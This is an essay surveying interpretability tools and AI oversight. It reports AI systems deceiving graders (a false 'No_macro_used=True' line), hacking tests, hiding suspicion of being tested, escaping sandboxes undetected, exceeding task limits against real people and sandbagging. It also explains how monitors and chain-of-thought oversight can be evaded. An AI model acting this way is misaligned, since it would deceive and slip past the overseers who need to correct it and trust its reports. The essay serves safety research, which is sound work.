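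Like a log of single concepts, the list doesn't show how the model has combined the words. In a comparison of auditing tools, an agent judged claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. In one transcript, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent considered too ambiguous to establish that the model suspected a test. The agent scored 4.5 out of 10 on that transcript, while an agent with a tool that produces sentences scored 10. However, the researchers had taken the correct answers from the sentence-producing tool's findings, so the scores measure agreement with that tool rather than accuracy.

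Nanda considers the lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders, and easier to use. He recommends it for suggesting explanations early in an investigation. He would treat a striking word as some evidence but not proof, and would like more data on how often the lens gives false alarms.

### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a round trip with two steps:

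1. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
2. A reconstructor, made from the same model's earlier layers, reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation.

If V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor, training makes this loss as small as possible:

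loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the result as a share of the variation in the activations, where h̄ is the average activation:

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both parts on summaries of ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 writes these summaries after being asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This training brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it further. The preparation is partly why the explanations are readable, but it also means that Opus 4.5's guesses about what thoughts look like have shaped how the tool describes them.

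Some explanations led to findings that people could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian. In one case, its NLA explanations described the user as a Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers then suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

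The explanations can also provide evidence of a model's intent. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The line was plainly false, but the model's written output did not explain why it was there. The NLA explanations described it as a trick to mislead the grader.

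Researchers can test an explanation by editing it. In the case where Opus 4.6 gave even numbers because a prompt rewarded them, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and fed both versions to the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two resulting activations as a steering direction. Adding it at a single token made the model give odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so this result is better evidence of a changed belief than one from an intervention that might only promote or suppress a word. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

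### A wrong description can still identify an activation

NLA explanations often contain false statements. One explanation of Opus 4.6 reading the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. People can catch errors like this by checking the text, but they have no similar way to check a statement about the model's reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a statement is reliable. Statements were more often true when they described the general theme of a text rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to determine whether an individual statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions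 improved.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is true. An explanation passes the test if it contains enough information to pick out the right activation, and a false description can do that. If a verbaliser always wrote "wants" when the model believed something, and "believes" when it wanted something, the reconstructor would learn to reverse the two words and could rebuild every activation perfectly. An inspector who read the explanations would confuse what the model believes with what it wants.

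A complete reversal is unlikely, because training begins with ordinary English summaries. The researchers also paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording. But these tests could not detect a consistent swap of "wants" and "believes", because a paraphrase or translation would preserve it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly distinguishes the quality of a reconstruction from the truth of each statement in the explanation.

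A verbaliser might also do well by guessing the surrounding text and rewriting it, without revealing anything about how the model processes it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on 12 models trained to give hints about a secret word, "moon", "ship" or "snow", without ever saying it. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the verbalisers had learned from the models before this training. The verbalisers could not have copied the word from the text, but they might have inferred it from the hints.

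Subtracting the original model's activations from the altered model's should remove much of what comes from the text alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) put these differences into words and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them, such as "Is this statement true?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions another model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words just before or after the activation. Unlike an NLA, an oracle lets the inspector ask directly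 about a particular suspicion.

The oracles also worked on models trained to keep secrets, which they had not encountered in training. On 20 models with secret words, an oracle gave the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. On models following a concealed instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. Methods that only question the model are harder to beat, but the oracles did at least as well as the best of them on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

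A question can also suggest its own answer. If an inspector asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle could give a plausible reply without using the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to about 10%, and one oracle confidently gave a made-up reason for an answer. Their training recipe was simple, and a better one might reduce these problems.

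*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that makes such answers easier to check. An encoder reduces each activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a second model, the decoder, answers the question from these concepts alone. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. When a Llama model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was the user's safety, while the decoder's answer was legal liability. The researchers then found that concepts related to liability were active, which supports the decoder's answer but does not prove it.

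The concepts need labels, which raises the familiar difficulties again. In one conversation, the model assumed that the user was a man, and the labels described the relevant concepts as the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

### How often do models silently suspect a test?

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA explanations showed signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, although the model, Opus 4.6, never said it suspected anything. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

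These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They read the explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and marked the whole transcript as suspicious if any one of them referred to a test. Even if only one explanation in a thousand did so by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be marked:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.05

The low rate on Claude.ai suggests that mistakes were rarer than this, at least in that setting. The method also missed suspicions in the blackmail test, where they appeared less often in the explanations than in the model's own writing. This was because the explanations came from only 50 tokens of a long answer, and could omit suspicion even when the model stated it openly nearby.

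Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the NLA measure in the expected direction. When they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, the NLA measure fell or stayed the same in all 11 sets of tests. The Jacobian lens showed a drop in all 11, which was statistically significant in eight. The tools therefore seem to track something related to suspicion, and comparisons between tests are more trustworthy than any single percentage. Nanda says a reading like this from the lens would moderately raise his estimate of the chance that a model had recognised a test without saying so.

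### Auditing games with one hidden objective

Auditing games, which Hubinger considered as a way to measure understanding, test whether investigators can use such clues to identify a model's aims correctly. The model that Marks and colleagues built in 2025 has become a standard target. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. An auditor who notices that the model adds chocolate to recipes still has to discover that its aim is to exploit supposed biases in reward models.

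In the original game, Marks and colleagues compared teams that could examine the model's internals with a team that could not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. When researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, success depended heavily on access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders helped the agents only when trained on data that included the invented documents, so the autoencoders may have worked mostly as a way to search for the incriminating text.

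The NLA team ruled out that route by training their tools only on general data and giving the auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, no access to the target's training data. The agent found the objective in 12% to 15% of audits with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias.

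This is a large relative improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. If attempts were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, ten audits would include at least one success about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88^10). Somebody would still have to recognise the right report among about nine wrong ones.

The NLA's success is also harder to interpret because its verbaliser started with the target model's weights, which had already been trained on the invented documents. The verbaliser may partly have drawn on what those weights had stored instead of decoding the objective from the activation. That would still help an auditor by exposing something the target had learned, but the explanation would be weaker evidence of what the target was representing at that moment. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases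 but not reward models.

When the agent could search the early training data that contained the documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. It mainly helped the agent see what the behaviours had in common.

### A benchmark of 56 models

A tool that works on one model may depend on some peculiarity of that model. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either examples of answers that kept the behaviour secret or a stricter method, KTO, that added penalties for confessing.

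An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having an auxiliary model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. This method requires no access to the target's internals.

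Tools that used internals included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, steering and activation oracles. Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of discretion | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Examples of discretion | Almost no change |
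| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

A tool can lower an agent's success by distracting it. One tool steered a model towards honesty, which often made the model admit to faults it did not have. The agent wasted effort investigating these faults, and the tool cut its overall success rate to 22.3%.

The agent could fail to use even an accurate clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers its tests expected. The autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. The agent did better with models that opposed AI regulation. With one version of these models, it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder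 features. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the tools that only question the model raised it to 15.

Examining a model's internals could still be useful for audits. The benchmark did not test NLAs or the Jacobian lens, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a separate game in which questioning models was not enough to identify those deliberately underperforming. But a new interpretability tool should have to beat a good search for revealing prompts, not just older interpretability tools, which set a much lower standard.

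### Would a natural aim be as easy to find?

Planted aims may be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. An aim that developed gradually over ordinary training might be spread more widely. Nanda makes a similar point about the word "bias" appearing beside a multiplication problem, saying that training a model on a narrow subject can keep that subject active all the time. A natural aim might become active only when the model had a chance to act on it.

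The aim would then take a lot of compute to find with an NLA. An agent's work might run to 100,000 tokens, and explaining every activation at one layer would take about 50 million tokens of text, so an inspector would have to sample. If the aim were visible at 20 of those 100,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 would have about a 1% chance of including one. The Jacobian lens needs little enough compute to run everywhere, and could help the inspector decide which tokens to examine more closely.

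A search for features with suspicious labels could also miss relevant ones. One feature responded most strongly to technical prose about nuclear physics, a conference in Tallinn and the expansion of the universe. An automatic labeller might well have called it "technical writing", and an alarm limited to features labelled "deception" would then have missed it. The Jacobian lens can be applied to a feature's direction as well as to an activation, and for this feature it gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The researchers concluded that the feature detects fabricated content, and it was also active in the blackmail test.

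Some misconduct may never appear in the part of the model that the lens can read. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that part while Claude was working with a Spanish passage. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The researchers conclude that well-practised skills can bypass these representations, and warn that a harmful habit might do the same if training reinforced it often enough.

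## Would knowing a model's plans be enough?

Knowing a model's plans would prevent some disasters, but it would not make the model safe to deploy. Even if an inspector could read every plan a model had on the day of its release, correctly and in plain English, the model might form a harmful plan later, or do harm without planning to. Developers can also reduce the danger without anyone knowing the plans.

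### Plans that form during use

An agent usually makes its plan after it receives a task. Until then, the inspector may find only general dispositions, such as a tendency to persist when something goes wrong. AISI once gave a model a hacking test that was impossible to pass because of a configuration mistake. AISI reports that the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage.

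An inspector who read the model's plans the day before would probably not have found this one, because it was a response to a mistake that nobody had noticed. They would have needed to know what the model does when it can't complete a task.

Agents also pick up goals and steps from their notes, from web pages and from other agents. A plan can even be spread across several agents. For example, a trial of a treatment that uses a virus needs ethics approval before the first patient is treated. Suppose one agent orders the virus, another books the patients for Monday, and a third moves the ethics meeting to Thursday because the room is full. Together they have scheduled an unapproved trial, although none of them planned one.

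The inspector could keep reading plans after release, but would have to read them fast enough to stop an action. This might catch a workaround like the one in AISI's test, but it would miss the unapproved trial unless someone compared what the three agents were doing. The inspector could instead try to predict which plans the model would form in every situation, but that requires knowing something close to the full mechanism.

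### A condition that no tester can produce

A plan may exist when a model is inspected but depend on a condition that testers can't create. In an extreme example that Hubinger took from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a model plans to behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that testers can't factor.

With a small number such as 3,233 (53 × 61), a tester could find the trigger by trying the 16 primes up to 53. With RSA-2048, a random prime of the right length has less than a one in 10^300 chance of being a factor. A tester could therefore know exactly what condition the trigger must meet and still be unable to find an input that meets it.

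Real models are unlikely to wait for prime factors, but they might wait for other evidence that is easier to check than to fake. A cautious deceptive model could treat every situation as a test until it saw such evidence.

This example favours reading plans over testing behaviour, because an inspector who found the rule would not need the factors. But the harmful part of the rule is inactive in every ordinary run, so a log of active plans might not include it. Researchers could alter the model's internals to see whether a small change makes it misbehave. Such a change might turn "misbehave if the factors appear" into "misbehave", but the test might also raise a false alarm about a safe model that can predict what a hostile opponent would do. The rule could also be so scrambled across the weights that no small change would trigger it, and checking whether two scrambled circuits compute the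 same thing can take an impractical amount of computation.

In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob disputes the conclusion some people draw from results like this, that interpretability cannot work even in principle. He accepts that a network could hide deception undetectably, but argues that trained networks are a special class, because training finds algorithms that can be learned, and these are unlikely to be as well hidden as cryptography allows. Similarly, no general method can prove how an arbitrary program will behave, but engineers have used mathematical proof to verify some advanced human-written software.

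This is a good reply for plans that arise during ordinary training. It is less reassuring if someone has planted a trigger or a capable model has helped build its successor, because that person or model could have chosen a form that is hard to find.

### Deception from harmless steps

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a model could come to deceive people through reasoning steps that are each harmless. He called the problem deep deceptiveness and illustrated it with a story about an AI system that designs experiments for a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it not to deceive, and it has an internal mechanism that shuts down deceptive thoughts.

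1. The system prepares an unusually long list of instructions and checks what could go wrong. Long lists have led to long delays before, and it estimates a chance of more than 1% that this one would halt the laboratory for 200 years.
2. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions. The system can't think about avoiding review, because the mechanism shuts those thoughts down, so its work on the problem keeps stalling.
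3. To get the work moving, the system tries a technique that has helped with other problems. It translates the situation into an abstract network of points and connections, and searches for the best route.
4. The search produces a solution: send a dozen or so smaller requests, wait for a particular weekday, then send the long list. The system has avoided careful review without ever thinking about deception.

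In the translated problem, a careful reviewer might be a connection with a weight of 10 and a careless one a connection with a weight of 1. The system would choose the lower-weight connection for the same reason it would when planning a delivery route, so a mechanism that blocked such choices would make it worse at ordinary planning. Soares argues that deceiving the operators really would help the system reach its goal. Developers can train it to avoid certain thoughts, but as it gets better at discovering useful facts, it gains more ways to discover that deception would help.

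Soares calls the story fanciful, and several unlikely things have to happen in it. The system has to misread ordinary delays badly enough to fear a 200-year closure, and it has to model its operators in detail without realising what it is doing to them. Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, thought the story looked more like a system failing to understand the consequences of its actions. He also wondered why the system would not find a more mundane workaround. Soares answers that the details don't matter, because any set of thinking tools flexible enough for hard problems can combine in ways its makers did not foresee.

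Another reply is that the system in the story has the goal of solving the biology problem but no equally strong goal of being honest with its operators. If it had both, it would apply the same ingenuity to noticing when a plan might mislead them. This would remove much of the danger, but nobody knows how to reliably give a system the second goal. A system with a slightly wrong idea of honesty might also resist having it corrected.

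Even an inspector who could read a model's plans perfectly could miss the problem. The final plan is to send a dozen short requests and then a long one on, say, a Thursday, and none of its steps involves lying. To see the problem, the inspector would have to know that Thursday's reviewer is careless, which is a fact about the laboratory rather than the model. But a rule that someone must check every long request thoroughly would stop the plan even if nobody understood it. The model in AISI's impossible test also tried to get around an obstacle, but its attempt was crude enough to set off an ordinary security alert.

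### Harm without a harmful plan

A model can also do harm while following a plan that everyone would approve of. Suppose a medical system gives 10,000 patients a drug that it estimates will kill one person in 10,000, when the true figure is one in 100. About 100 patients would die instead of one. An inspector who read the system's plan would correctly conclude that it was trying to cure people. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) therefore includes mistakes in what people overseeing AI need to detect, and notes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its work.

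The sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025 is probably a real example of a model causing harm without planning to. According to *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, the chatbot urged people to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that its behaviour was "off". Nothing suggests that the model planned to hurt anyone, and a tendency to please people would be enough to explain the harm.

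When people misuse a model, the harmful plan is theirs. If a fraudster asks for a polite letter from a bank, the model's plan may be only to write one.

### Reading what the model writes

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can show a plan much more directly than a feature log because sentences mark who does what to whom, what is negated and what is hypothetical.

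Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that developers should monitor models' written reasoning and preserve their ability to do so. They gave two reasons why this might work. The first is that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 layers of computation in a row before it produces a token. To carry out a longer chain of reasoning, it has to write something down and read it back in at the first layer.

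The other reason is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. Models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before doing so. A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch misconduct, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done the harmful reasoning in its activations.

Even on a task that requires writing, the text may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning. A model could in theory use ordinary words with private meanings, although training on human text makes this less likely. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor written reasoning fragile, since developers could lose it by rewarding shorter or nicer-looking reasoning, or adopting designs that reason without words. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,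 likewise advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

Several studies have found that written reasoning can leave out what drove an answer or justify a decision after the fact. How much it leaves out depends heavily on training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate reasoning from 0 to 4 on how completely and clearly it led to the answer. On hard science questions, an open model from OpenAI scored 3.79 before it was trained to reason more briefly and 3.48 afterward. Both scores are high, but they measure whether the text is enough to reach the answer, and the model may have reached it another way.

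They also studied a model that had learned to conceal in its reasoning that its code only appeared to work. A monitor reading the reasoning detected 1.4% of these cases. To repair such models, the researchers reward reasoning that is informative about what the model goes on to do:

reward = log(probability of the output given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that output over several samples of reasoning)

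Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other samples of reasoning. The average of the four probabilities is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the reasoning made no difference to the output, the reward would be 0. After training with this reward and a limit on how far the meaning of the reasoning could shift, the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cases of cheating, which was a large improvement but still less than half. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest cases.

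### How monitorable are the models of late 2026?

Until recently, the evidence on leading models was fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that monitors without access to the reasoning did far worse. In separate tests, OpenAI found that models had little control over what appeared in their reasoning, but it did not know why or whether this would last.

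OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra weakened both findings. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that AISI's review reached the same conclusion, and that Britain's AI minister said Astra had greater control over what appears in its reasoning. In the dispute that followed in September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki had signed the 2025 paper calling for developers to measure and report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

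The change was also faster than forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which Astra had to answer without written reasoning. The model probably had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

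In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives some of the figures. Without writing any steps, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study has no data on how often models leave content out without being told to.

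OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models and some design changes improve models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning.

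These results make it harder to defend a safety case that relies on monitoring a model's written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that developers show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and that monitors can understand what it writes. A cyberattack that takes days to plan is a much longer task than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so models may still need written reasoning for the largest projects. But developers will have to test this again for each new model.

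### Does anyone have to know the plans?

People trust surgeons and bank clerks without reading their plans. A hospital relies on a surgeon's training and record, and on colleagues in the operating theatre. A bank limits what one clerk can do alone. Developers can likewise judge a model's safety by what it can do, what it has access to, and how it has behaved.

If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its plans matter much less. The difficulty is proving the weakness, since a model might hide an ability. Hubinger has set out what evaluators must assume for different tests to be trustworthy:

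| What evaluators do | What they must assume |
|---|---|
| Give the model tasks without further training | The model isn't choosing its answers to influence the result |
| Reward the model for success at the task, then test it | The model isn't withholding the successes that training would reinforce |
| Train the model on worked examples, then test it on similar tasks | The model can't interfere with the way training changes it |

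Hubinger thinks the last assumption will probably remain safe to make until models are well beyond human ability. There can therefore be strong evidence that a model is weak, but not once it is capable enough to be dangerous.

Limits on access can then help. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during a hacking test and taken sustained action against real people. AISI responded with measures that don't depend on knowing what the agents will plan next time. The measures, described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), are tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how the institute designs its tests.

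But models are getting better at evading such limits. In AISI's December study, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). 凤凰网科技 adds that AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

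A good record is also weaker evidence for a model than for a surgeon. Developers can test a model far more often than a hospital can test a surgeon, but the model may detect that it is being tested. A fault in a model is present in every copy, whereas one surgeon's malice doesn't affect other surgeons. A model's past behaviour is a better reason to trust it in routine work than in new situations.

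### Combining imperfect safeguards

Nanda argued in 2025 that no single method is likely to be highly reliable for AI systems far more capable than people. His rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He used to believe that interpretability was the realistic route to such reliability, because a deceptive model can fake its answers more easily than its thoughts. He now thinks this argument compares the known faults of behavioural tests with an idealised version of interpretability, when interpretability tools also make errors and miss things. More generally, he doubts anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations.

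He recommends combining methods that fail for different reasons. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of serious misconduct. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same case only 0.1% of the time, which would meet the 99.9% standard:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But if 4% of cases involve a kind of misconduct that all three monitors miss, the combined system misses at least 4%, or 40 times as much. Adding a fourth monitor with the same blind spot would barely help. Internal evidence can therefore be valuable even when it is less accurate than a behavioural test, if it catches cases the test misses. Developers can also use one method to strengthen another. For example, they can edit a model's written reasoning to conclude that the model isn't being tested, then see whether its behaviour changes.

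Nanda allows for one large exception. If many AI systems did interpretability research, they might make discoveries he can't predict. People would then need reasons to trust those systems' work.

### Useful tools or deep understanding?

If interpretability is one safeguard among several, it might seem best to judge it by how much it improves the others. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind adopted roughly this pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a measurable problem related to safety and keep the methods that outperform simpler alternatives.

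This standard risks gradually replacing the aim of understanding models. Methods for examining a model's internals are slow and expensive to develop. If they have to beat cheap behavioural methods from the start, researchers may abandon work that would have become useful later. A method can also succeed without explaining much. Natural language autoencoders helped an agent find a planted aim more often, but nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence in their output, and some of those sentences are false. The higher success rate may be enough for an auditor, but predicting how the model will behave in a new situation also requires an explanation.

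Goodfire argues for the ambitious goal of eventually tracing a model's faults to their causes and repairing them, as programmers do with software. Like Potts, it expects networks to be easier to study than living things, and it adds that researchers can repeat any experiment as often as they like. Its essay estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full-time, so slow progress so far may be a poor guide to what is possible.

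Vaintrob's view lies somewhere in between. He doesn't expect anyone to understand every neuron in a model, and doesn't think they need to. Engineers can check whether a bridge is stable without tracking every crystal in the steel. If deception is also a large-scale pattern, and only a few such patterns are active at each token, checking every token for it might take little compute. He considers this plausible but doesn't predict it, and he takes seriously the worry that powerful AI will arrive before the methods do. Soares's story is a difficult case for the proposal, because the system in it never has a deceptive thought for the check to find.

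The choice between the two approaches affects what a regulator could reasonably require. Pragmatic methods can already provide evidence for a release decision, although none can settle it alone. If regulators required a full account of a model's mechanism today, no developer could comply, so the rule would in effect ban deployment until the ambitious programme succeeded.
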